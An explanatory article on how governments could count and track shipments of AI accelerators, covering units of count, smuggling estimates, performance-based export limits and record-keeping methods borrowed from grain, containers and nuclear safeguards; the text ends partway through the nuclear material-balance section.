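# Counting and tracking shipments of AI chips in standard units

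## AI chips as shipped goods, and why governments want to count them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The usual example is the H100, released in 2022 by Nvidia, the American company that supplies most of the world's accelerators. Accelerators run in data centres, often tens of thousands together. A factory makes the chips, other firms build them into larger machines, and lorries, ships and aircraft carry those machines to the buyer. A government or treaty body could in principle count the chips along the way.

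Hardware gets this attention partly because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to contain. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 paper from a Georgetown University think tank, starts from the premise that general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for controls. Anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost, which isn't possible with a chip such as the H100.

### From die to freight container

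The word "chip" can mean any of several nested objects, so a record that doesn't specify which one was counted can be wrong by a factor of eight or seventy-two.

| Level | What it is | Accelerators inside |
|---|---|---|
| Die | A rectangle of silicon, cut from a wafer, that holds the circuits | One, or half of one in designs that join two dies |
| Packaged chip | The die or dies, joined to stacks of memory on a common base | 1 |
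| Module or card | The packaged chip on a circuit board with power and data connectors | 1 |
| Server | A chassis with accelerators, ordinary processors, networking and cooling | Usually 8 |
| Rack | A cabinet of linked accelerators that works as one large machine | 72 in Nvidia's recent design |
| Crate | The shipping box around a server or rack | Whatever the machine holds |
| Freight container | A steel box, usually 20 or 40 feet long | Hundreds, or over a thousand |

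A single card weighs little more than a kilogram, and a traveller could put several in a suitcase. Nvidia's own server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and its rack of 72 accelerators about 1.4 tonnes, or 16 to 19 kilograms per accelerator. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, used to insist that such machines were too big to smuggle. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers, worth roughly $40 million, into China. That is about $540,000 per server, which suggests they were eight-accelerator servers rather than full racks. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* cites New York Times reporting that the alleged operation relied on forklifts and shipping containers.

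The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes approximately 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers. A few companies design the chips, and TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. It or a contractor then cuts the wafers into dies and packages them with memory, much of which comes from South Korea. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build the finished modules into servers and racks, in Taiwan, the United States, Mexico and elsewhere, and ship them to data centre operators around the world, either directly or through distributors and resellers. Because more companies handle the chips at each step, counting them looks most feasible near the factory and gets harder the further they travel.

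### Two reasons to count

Export control is the reason for counting AI chips that already has legal force. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. If an exporter may sell to a data centre in Malaysia but not to one in Shanghai, somebody has to check whether the chips stayed in Malaysia. Moving them to a place or user that the authorisation does not allow is known in the trade as diversion. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual method in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published by the news site Transformer. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them, ships them on to China and vanishes. Consignments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at once. The papers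 for the first shipment may be accurate, because the breach happens later, when the chips are sent on to China.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require companies to have some way to track where advanced chips are. It had not become law by mid-November 2026. At that time, it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

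The other reason is still hypothetical. If states agreed to limit some kind of AI development, each would want evidence that the others were complying, and a count of accelerators might supply part of it. The phrase people most often quote for this idea comes from an appendix on arms control in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report that grew out of an expert workshop in San Francisco. The report notes that a chip can perform only a finite and known number of operations per second, and that each chip "has to be produced using physical materials that are countable, trackable, and inspectable."

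The sentence claims less than its reputation suggests, because its three adjectives describe the materials used to make chips. The appendix still suggests that computing power is therefore potentially open to the tools that governments use on other physical goods, such as export controls and on-site inspections. A footnote calls the discussion exploratory and notes major practical challenges. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk quotes the sentence without the footnote and credits it to researchers from OpenAI, although the contributors came from many institutions. The essay adds that tracking physical objects is not a difficult technical problem when very few companies produce them, given coordination and incentives. That claim depends heavily on incentives, because the holders of the chips that governments most want to track have the strongest reason to hide them.

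### How many, and at what price

No public register of AI chips exists. The fullest public figures are estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing performance of one H100 chip. The hardware in that total needs over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

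The total is growing fast. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, lists 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei, or about 4.5 million altogether. At that rate, a year's shipments would total 18 million, more than the January estimate of all deliveries by the main suppliers up to then.

Nvidia shipped fewer physical chips than the H100-equivalent count, because each newer chip counts as more than one H100. Epoch's figures imply that one B200, from the generation after the H100, is worth about 2.5 H100s. If Nvidia had shipped only B200s that quarter, it would have shipped about 1.2 million; including older models would raise the number somewhat. Each chip weighs 16 to 19 kilograms with its share of the server and rack, so the total would be roughly 20,000 tonnes. By weight alone, that would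 fill fewer than a thousand forty-foot containers, and a large container ship carries several times as many. This is a rough estimate, since crates take up room and much of this freight goes by air. The goods are few and heavy compared with most of what customs services handle.

AI chips are also expensive. The Asterisk essay put the price of an A100 or H100 at $10,000 to $40,000 in 2023. The smuggling cases that Epoch has since collected imply manufacturers' prices of about $25,000 for an H100, and $31,000 to $34,000 per chip for shipments that included many B200s. Brokers in China got more, and three of the deals in the same collection work out to close to $50,000 a chip.

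### The smuggling estimates and Nvidia's reply

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is a simulated 90% confidence interval that combines two estimates of the total, one based on the supply side of the trade and one on the demand side.

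At the export end, Epoch listed the diversion cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up most of that total. Epoch then discounted the allegations, since few have been proven in court and some of the chips may never have reached China, and scaled the result up to account for undetected cases. Its median estimate of the share of diversion that comes to light was 25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100e. The detection rate affects this figure more than any other input and has the least evidence behind it.

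At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an upper bound of 2.3 million.

The published range is a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on the export side. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Several of the same cases appear in both, so the errors are partly related and the true uncertainty may be a little wider than the published range. Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the 2024 flow at about 140,000 chips, based partly on a search of three Chinese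 online marketplaces that found 132 listings and an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s (CNAS 2025). But Epoch built its vendor model on the one from CNAS, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker support than it appears.

Nvidia has long played down chip diversion. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang said in 2025. By October 2026 the company was instead saying that the authorities and the press had found only a negligible amount compared with the computing capacity China already has. It said this in a statement to MIT Technology Review, which the Argentine news site Infobae relayed. Huang resigned on 12 November. On 1 December he testified under oath in Congress and accepted that some chips had ended up in China, according to a committee member's account in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

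Whether Epoch and Nvidia can both be right depends on which total the smuggled chips are compared with and which allegations one accepts. Epoch's median estimate is about 3% of the world's accelerators, but about a third of China's. Nvidia chose China as its comparison, and the publicly alleged cases alone equal roughly a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made at home. A stricter reader could reject most of those allegations. In the largest case, against Supermicro employees, prosecutors put the scheme at $2.5 billion but expressly claim only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, which would be around 29,000 H100e. Nvidia's view is defensible if one counts only chips expressly alleged to have reached China. However, that view requires assuming that almost no smuggling goes undetected, which seems unlikely because smugglers work to hide it.

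### Existence, location and use

The argument over smuggling has lasted partly because nobody outside the companies can determine exactly how many chips exist. To estimate Nvidia's output, Epoch AI takes the company's reported revenue, splits it between chip models with the help of remarks on earnings calls, and divides by estimated prices. For the A100 in a quarter at the start of 2022, it can narrow the number only to between 113,000 and 191,000. Counting chips at the factory would replace such ranges with a single figure, and this is the easiest count to imagine because there are so few producers. A factory count would not by itself expose diversion, because it would include smuggled chips without showing where they went.

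Finding out where chips are requires a record that someone updates after delivery. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that current rules lack a reliable mechanism for this. Comparing counts can reveal a discrepancy without showing where the chips went, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports that Epoch cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's checks of its sites found servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to ask questions, but Epoch's model allows for anything from none to all of the missing chips having gone to China. Megaspeed maintains that it complies with export law.

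National customs figures leave a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it is measured in dollars, so it can't be used to count accelerators.

A count of chips doesn't show what they are used for, but it does set an upper limit, because a known number of chips with known top speeds can perform only so many operations in a month. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggests that an auditor could use this limit to see that an organisation has much more computing power than its declared project needed, and ask what the rest was for. A count also doesn't show who is using the chips, since owners can rent them out. Chinese companies can rent accelerators in data centres abroad, which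 American rules generally permitted when Epoch made its estimate. The estimate leaves out this rented capacity, which the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, requires licences for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and separately caps the computing power that Chinese firms may rent. Shipping records can help officials enforce the licence requirement, but to enforce the cap they will need to know who the data centres' customers are.

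## Choosing the unit to count

A record of chip shipments needs a unit to count. The unit could be an object, such as a chip, a server, a rack or a whole container. It could also be a lot, meaning a group of items that moves under one number, or an amount of computing performance, added up over all the chips in a shipment. The choice depends on whether an official can count the units without opening anything, whether the count stays correct if somebody removes part of the contents, whether the trade already ships in those units, and whether the count gives the amount of computing power.

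| Unit | Countable without opening | Still right if contents go missing | Matches how the trade ships | Gives computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | No, once it is inside a server | Yes | Partly, since most chips travel inside machines | If the record names the model |
| Server | Yes, with one to a crate | No | Yes | If the record names the model and number of chips |
| Rack | Yes | No | Yes, for the newest machines | If the record names the model and number of chips |
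| Container of fixed content | Yes | No | Only for modular data centres | If every container holds the same model |
| Lot | Only the packages | No | Yes | If the list of contents names the models |
| Performance total | No, it is a calculation | No, someone has to recalculate | No | Yes |

An inspector can count the racks in a warehouse in a few minutes, but the count is the same whether each rack holds 72 accelerators or 71. A count of chips avoids this problem because nobody can remove part of a chip and leave the rest working, so the count stays right however often the owner repacks them. But to count chips, someone has to open the servers or trust a list. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests giving every AI chip a unique identifier, which inspectors could catalogue and compare with the inventory a country has declared.

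A lot is the most flexible unit because the shipper decides what goes into it, so the number of lots means almost nothing without a list of what each one contains.

A larger unit to count is the data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise against relying on this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit concerned with the risk that AI causes human extinction. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over many sites, and they think a secret data centre may be hard to find. It is easier to start with chips because their supply chain is narrow, but they would still monitor both chips and data centres.

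### What the standard box did for freight

The obvious model for a standard unit is the shipping container. The port economists Notteboom and Rodrigue note that carriers had always understood the benefit of bundling goods into larger loads but lacked the equipment. The International Organization for Standardization set up a committee on freight containers in 1961, and standard dimensions followed in the mid-1960s. The committee has since standardised almost everything about the container, including how it stacks, the locks that fasten it to a ship or lorry, and the terms used to describe it. In 2025 the world had about 45 to 50 million twenty-foot units of these containers.

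These standards cover only the outside of the container. A crane driver can lift any standard container without knowing what is in it, so the system works well for handling cargo but badly for counting goods. An empty container takes up as much room on a ship as a full one, and Notteboom and Rodrigue estimate that empties make up about 20% of the containers that ports handle. Anyone who estimated trade by counting containers at a port would therefore include many empty ones.

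Containers have their own numbers, and shippers declare what they have packed, but those are records about the box, and someone has to make sure they are accurate. Some newer containers also have sensors that show whether the doors opened on the way. These help to establish that the contents haven't changed since packing, but they don't identify the contents.

### Fixing the contents as well

A government could go further than the freight industry and standardise the contents of each box. If manufacturers had to ship accelerators in boxes of a fixed number, say 288, anyone could work out the total by counting the boxes and multiplying. There seems to be no published proposal for this.

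The nearest ideas fix the size of a group of chips to limit what the chips can do, rather than to make them easier to count. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, mentions selling chips in fixed sets as one possible way to stop buyers from training models without permission. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could handle users' requests but couldn't usefully join other groups in a large training run. A government that adopted either idea would also get a convenient counting unit.

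I think the best argument for fixed-content containers is that they would make accelerators shipped any other way easy to recognize as illegal. At present, a pallet of eight-chip servers on a lorry in Malaysia is ordinary commerce, and a customs officer who suspects diversion has to find out where it is going. If the law allowed accelerators to travel only in the standard container, shipping the servers loose would itself be a breach. Officers could also count the chips quickly, without technical training or opening delicate and commercially sensitive machines. Because so few companies make accelerators, a packing rule would bind only a handful of firms at the start.

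Whoever packs a standard-size box can put in 280 chips instead of 288, or include broken ones, and the outside will look the same. Inspectors could watch the packing and seal the door, but then the count would depend on the inspectors and the seal, and the standard size would add little.

A bigger problem is that a transport box is empty an hour after it reaches the data centre, and from then on the chips are in servers and racks again. Smugglers usually divert chips after a legal first delivery, so a count of boxes would be most reliable before that delivery, when diversion is least likely.

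The container also fits the market badly. The US government proposed to let orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the trade's usual term for accelerators like Nvidia's) through without a licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the overwhelming majority of orders were below that size. Many came from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. A box of 288 chips is no use to a laboratory that wants 16. The government could allow smaller boxes, down to a crate with one eight-chip server, but the trade already ships chips in roughly that way. Spare parts would need an exemption, which smugglers would presumably try to exploit.

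The proposal for a new box looks weak as a general rule because Nvidia's rack of 72 accelerators already gives officials a unit with known contents. Requiring manufacturers to ship racks complete, and to record every exception, would provide much of the same benefit.

### Data centres that stay in the container

The objection about arrival doesn't apply when chips are delivered inside a shipping container and stay there. GIGABYTE, a Taiwanese computer maker, sells a data centre built into a standard container. The version for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 holds 288 GPUs in four racks, with five more racks for networking and management. Chillers and power equipment come separately. Techzine's *Containerized data centers help avoid many pitfalls in AI deployments* describes a similar product from HPE, an American server maker, and the Dutch firm Contour. Contour builds the containers and installs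 the hardware at its own site while builders prepare the destination. After delivery, the units need outside electricity and water.

Counting these containers is useful as long as the owner leaves the contents alone, but the number of chips per container varies. GIGABYTE lists 288 GPUs for each of its four Nvidia versions and 256 for its AMD version. Versions with the same number of chips can also differ in power use. The computing equipment in one 288-GPU version draws 0.56 megawatts, and in another it draws 1.12. An official who knew only that a site had ten GIGABYTE containers could put the number of accelerators between 2,560 and 2,880, but would know much less about their combined performance.

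Technicians also have to get in for repairs, so the door can't stay sealed for years. And because a container is built to move, a lorry could remove 288 accelerators together with their racks and cabling. GIGABYTE mentions customers who set up a mobile data centre during a surge in demand and take it apart and relocate it afterwards.

GIGABYTE presents the product as a supplement to conventional data centres, not a replacement. A law requiring every buyer to use one would force the industry to build differently, which is a large change to impose just to make counting easier.

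### What one missing unit means

If a manufacturer ships 100,000 accelerators, the choice of unit determines how many items there are to count and how many accelerators are unaccounted for when one item is missing.

| Unit | Chips in each | Units in the shipment | Share of the chips lost with one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Eight-chip server | 8 | 12,500 | 0.008% |
| Rack | 72 | 1,389 | 0.072% |
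| GIGABYTE container | 288 | 348 | 0.288% |

A missing container is hard to overlook, because an inspector who expected 348 containers would notice that there were 347. At $30,000 a chip, the missing container would be worth about $8.6 million. Counting containers would not reveal a single missing chip, though the loss would be far smaller.

A count of servers or containers can be correct even when accelerators are missing from inside them. A thief who took one accelerator from every server would steal 12,500, an eighth of the shipment, without changing the server count. Taking one from every container would yield only 348, but the thief could empty every container without changing the container count.

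The shipment also doesn't divide evenly into racks, because it fills 1,388 and leaves 64 chips over. Under a strict fixed-content rule, the buyer would have to take 8 extra chips to fill the racks, or 224 extra to fill the containers. Otherwise officials would have to allow part-filled boxes, and they could no longer get the number of chips by multiplying the number of boxes by the chips each one holds.

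### Measuring the computing power

None of the physical units measures what governments mostly care about, which is how much computing the chips can do. American export rules use a figure called total processing performance (TPP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, give the formula as:

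TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These two steps account for the 2 in the formula. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. MacTOPS must be based on the non-sparse speed, which excludes a shortcut for skipping zeros that can double the advertised figure.

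An H100 performs 989 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

AMD rates its MI325X, a competitor to Nvidia's chips, at about 1,307 trillion steps a second on numbers of the same length:

2 × 653.5 × 16 = 20,912 TPP

The MI325X therefore counts as about 1.32 H100-equivalents. Its TPP is also just below 21,000, the ceiling in a January 2026 rule on sales to China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

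Multiplying by the bit length keeps chips comparable when they work with shorter numbers. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but each number is half as long, so the TPP stays about the same.

A TPP total is the best single number available, but it doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, which makes it noticeably better at running large models. The people who write the rules evidently don't rely on performance alone. Scher and colleagues think memory matters less than speed overall, but their draft limits both, and the January 2026 rule also caps how fast data can move between memory and processor.

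An official can't see a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by looking at a server and has to get it from the chip's model and the manufacturer's specifications. So a total in TPP always depends on a count of chips, and any error in that count carries into the total.

### Quotas written in computing power

A quota needs a number and a rule for which chips to add together. The number gets most of the attention, but the rule may be easier to exploit.

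In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, created a low-volume licence exception. *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let a company receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of advanced chips in a calendar year without a licence, provided that neither it nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. That limit allowed 1,699 H100s, though people usually give the figure as 1,700, which would total 26,900,800 TPP.

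The limit covered the total a company received from all its suppliers, so no supplier could tell from its own books whether a sale would exceed it. BIS relied on the buyer, who had to certify that it hadn't reached the limit and send an email once it had. Exporters had to give notice beforehand only when a shipment came to 3,200,000 TPP, about 202 H100s.

Burga predicted that the exception would be the weakest part of the controls. It capped imports for each company but not for each country, and anyone can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. Six shell companies could have imported 10,000 H100s, as many as in the largest smuggled consignments that Grunewald describes. BIS counted companies with the same ultimate parent as one, but that helps only if officials know who the parent is. Burga wanted to cut the allowance to 200 H100s in less trusted countries and reserve the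 higher figure for chips with security features such as location checks.

The same package of regulations, known as the AI diffusion rule, set caps for whole countries. According to the White House, buyers in a country that wasn't a close ally could together purchase the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs, or 100,000 if their government signed a security arrangement with the United States. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) shows that officials counted these purchases in TPP. Fifty thousand H100s come to about 791 million TPP.

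A country's running total would not have covered every chip there, because it would have left out orders under the 1,700-GPU line and purchases by companies that BIS had approved as verified end users. A single approved company could have bought up to 320,000 GPUs over two years, more than six times the basic national cap. The government never enforced the diffusion rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule on chip licences and rented computing power formally rescinded it, together with the low-volume exception.

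The rule's cap on what Chinese firms may rent is also written in TPP. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold applies across linked data centres to stop operators from splitting the capacity between buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these include sites that share resources or balance workloads as a unified whole. A data centre can cross the threshold by taking on a new customer, even if it receives no new chips.

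MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has the lowest threshold. It would require countries to bring any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (253,184 TPP) into a monitored facility. The same would apply to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Ten H200s would exceed the memory limit, although they are well under the computing limit. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be covered, as would a single rack of 72 newer chips.

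Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly by working out how long an illegal training run would take. Their draft would require monitoring for training that uses more than 10²² operations and would ban training above 10²⁴. Using 8-bit numbers and running at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. They also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcement would be hard. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding one with fewer than 100.

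With a limit this low, the record has to track units smaller than racks or containers. One eight-chip B200 server exceeds the limit by itself, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, or 20 in total. Losing track of a single server would therefore mean losing track of hardware that the treaty would require a government to declare.

### How a fixed number ages

A limit on the number of chips gets looser as chips improve. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992. A limit of 1,000 chips would have allowed about 5 million TPP in A100s, 16 million in H100s and 40 million in B200s. The permitted computing power would have grown eightfold in two generations with no change in the law.

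BIS came close to this problem in early 2026, when it drafted a rule with tiers based on the number of chips. TrendForce, relaying Reuters, describes possible licences even for orders under 1,000 chips, assurances between governments for orders of up to 100,000, and on-site inspections for installations near 200,000. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai gives the lowest tier as fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, or chips with equivalent computing capacity. Including equivalent chips turns the count into a performance limit. The government withdrew the draft within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, so nobody had to apply that limit.

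Using different reference chips can also cause confusion. The draft used the GB300, MIRI uses the H100, and CNAS (2026) states possible exports to China in H200s. An H100-equivalent and an H200-equivalent represent the same TPP, but a GB300 has more than twice as much, so the same total TPP may be counted as 1,000 chips in one document and more than 2,000 in another.

A limit in TPP doesn't loosen when chips get faster. If the diffusion rule had survived, its basic national cap would have allowed 50,000 H100s but only about 20,000 B200s. The cap would still have become outdated. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation, which is a reason to lower a limit over time. But the world's stock of chips also keeps growing, and buyers will press for a higher limit. The cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents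 per country was only about 1% of what the main suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. BIS declined to announce allocations for later years, partly because the industry was changing.

Whoever revises a limit will have to recalculate how much each holder already has, which requires knowing which chips it holds. The registers in MIRI's draft would list the type, quantity and location of the chips in every cluster, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. An official could calculate TPP from such a list under any formula, but couldn't identify the chips from a total of 791 million TPP or a note that 348 containers had arrived.

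## Records borrowed from bulk goods

A list of chips goes out of date as soon as somebody moves one, so officials also need to record movements. Similar records already exist for other goods. Grain merchants track cargoes that change owner at sea, and governments keep accounts of uranium and of chemicals that could go into weapons or drugs. Most of these methods were designed for goods that people measure by weight and can't tell apart. Chips are separate objects, so some of the methods should work better for them than for grain, and others don't work at all.

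### The papers behind a cargo of wheat

Suppose a merchant ships 50,000 tonnes of wheat from the United States to Egypt. Once the wheat is aboard, the ship's master or an agent signs a bill of lading, which is a receipt for the cargo and evidence of the contract to carry it. It is usually also a document of title, so whoever holds the original can collect the wheat in Egypt. If the merchant makes the bill out "to order" instead of naming a buyer, he can sell the cargo during the voyage by endorsing the bill to someone else.

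A bill of lading is a receipt only for what the carrier could check. A ship's master can see that the holds are full and the wheat looks sound, but he often notes on the bill that he doesn't know the wheat's weight or quality. For a container that the shipper packed and closed, the usual wording is "said to contain", and the carrier vouches only for the container itself. A bill for a sealed crate of servers would have the same weakness, because the number of accelerators inside would still be the shipper's claim.

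An order bill would also let buyers resell the right to collect a thousand accelerators several times before the ship docked, and none of those buyers would have to appear on the export papers. Air freight mostly avoids this, because an air waybill names the consignee (the party the shipment is addressed to) and doesn't carry title. A government that wanted to track chips could require a named consignee for sea freight too.

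The wheat also needs a certificate of quality. An inspector takes samples during loading, mixes them and tests the mixture, and the certificate gives the grade and moisture content of the whole lot. A few kilograms can represent thousands of tonnes because the wheat is fairly well mixed. A similar certificate would have some use for chips. If an inspector picked 20 chips at random from a lot of 1,000 and found 20 working H100s, most of the others would probably be H100s too. But the test wouldn't show whether all 1,000 were there, which is the main thing a chip record has to establish.

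The weight of the wheat comes from scales at each port or from a draught survey. The surveyor reads how deep the ship sits with and without the cargo, and works out the cargo's weight from the water it displaces. The weights at loading and discharge almost never agree exactly. Wheat dries out, dust blows away, some grain stays in the corners of the hold, and a draught survey alone can be off by 0.5%. The trade therefore commonly tolerates a shortage of around 0.5%, or 250 tonnes on this cargo, before anyone has to pay for it.

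Chips can be counted without weighing them, but a scale could be a cheap way to check a closed crate. Nvidia's server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and a single card weighs a little over one, so removing a card would make the server nearly 1% lighter, which an industrial scale can detect. The check would need an expected weight for each machine, since buyers order servers with different disks and power supplies. A thief could defeat it by replacing the card with scrap metal of the same weight.

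### A container number and its check digit

If the wheat travels in containers, each container has a number in the format set by the international standard ISO 6346. The first three letters identify the owner, who registers them with the Bureau International des Containers (BIC). The fourth letter gives the type of equipment, with U for an ordinary freight container. The owner chooses the next six digits, and a final check digit lets a computer catch typing errors.

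To work out the check digit, replace each letter with a number, starting from A = 10 and skipping multiples of 11. Multiply the ten values by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, add the products and divide by 11. The remainder is the check digit, except that a remainder of 10 becomes 0. For an invented container, CHPU 400288, the calculation is:

| Character | C | H | P | U | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
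| Value | 13 | 18 | 27 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Product | 13 | 36 | 108 | 256 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 256 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

The products add up to 6,877, which is 625 × 11 + 2, so the full number is CHPU 400288 2. If a clerk swaps two digits and types 400828, the total becomes 6,109 and the remainder is 4 instead of 2, so the computer rejects the entry.

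A check digit would be worth adding to the identification numbers of chips and racks to catch typing errors, since warehouse staff and customs clerks in several countries would have to type them. It wouldn't protect against fraud, because a smuggler could use the public formula to calculate a valid number for a box that doesn't exist, or copy the number of one that does. Tying a number to one object requires physical marks and seals.

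### Four models of custody

Certified wheat looks the same as other wheat, so certification schemes need rules about which goods may be mixed. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, a certification body, recognises all four common models of chain of custody (the documented sequence of who held the goods).

| Model | What happens to certified wheat | Could another chip replace a diverted one on paper? |
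|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Wheat from one farm stays separate all the way to the buyer | No, if the record lists each chip |
| Segregated | Wheat from several certified farms may mix, but never with ordinary wheat | Yes, another approved chip |
| Mass balance | Certified and ordinary wheat mix, and a firm may sell only as much certified wheat as it bought | Yes, any chip of the same model or performance |
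| Book-and-claim | Farmers sell certificates separately from the wheat | Yes, and the holder doesn't need to have a chip at all |

Suppose a distributor in Malaysia receives two approved lots of 100 H100s, for two customers, and smuggles the first lot to China. Under identity preservation, the first customer's chips are missing and no others can take their place. Under segregation, the distributor can show an inspector the second lot both times when asked for each lot separately. An inspector who counted both lots together would find 100 chips missing, but under mass balance the distributor could make up the shortfall by buying 100 second-hand H100s from outside the record system. Under book-and-claim, the distributor could make it up by buying certificates for 100 chips in Texas. Book-and-claim may suit a soap maker who wants to pay for better palm oil farming, but it doesn't help an inspector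 find out where chips are.

Whether replacement matters depends on the purpose of the record. If a treaty only capped the computing power in Malaysia, any H100 could replace another, and a mass balance in TPP would be enough. But an export licence concerns where particular chips went, so replacing diverted chips with others would hide the breach.

No register covers every chip in the world, so a smuggler can replace diverted chips from a large unrecorded stock. If a register did cover every chip, each replacement would leave a gap where it was taken from. Until a register is nearly complete, identity preservation is the only one of these models that reliably exposes a diverted chip.

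### Closing the books on nuclear material

A state that controls nuclear material has to keep track of it inside plants as well as between them. The standard method is the material balance. An operator periodically works out how much material a plant should hold, measures how much it does hold, and explains any difference. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks these accounts in countries that have agreed to inspections. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the equation:

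MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is the material unaccounted for. PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, or what should be there. If a plant opens with 100 tonnes, receives 50, ships 45 and finds 104.6 at the closing count, then:

MUF = (100 + 50 − 45) − 104.6 = 0.4 tonnes

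The missing 0.4 tonnes may be stuck in the plant's pipes and filters, or may only reflect the small errors present in every measurement. The U.S. Department of Energy therefore expects a non-zero result from any plant that handles material in bulk. The operator combines the uncertainties in the four quantities to calculate how large a gap measurement error could produce.

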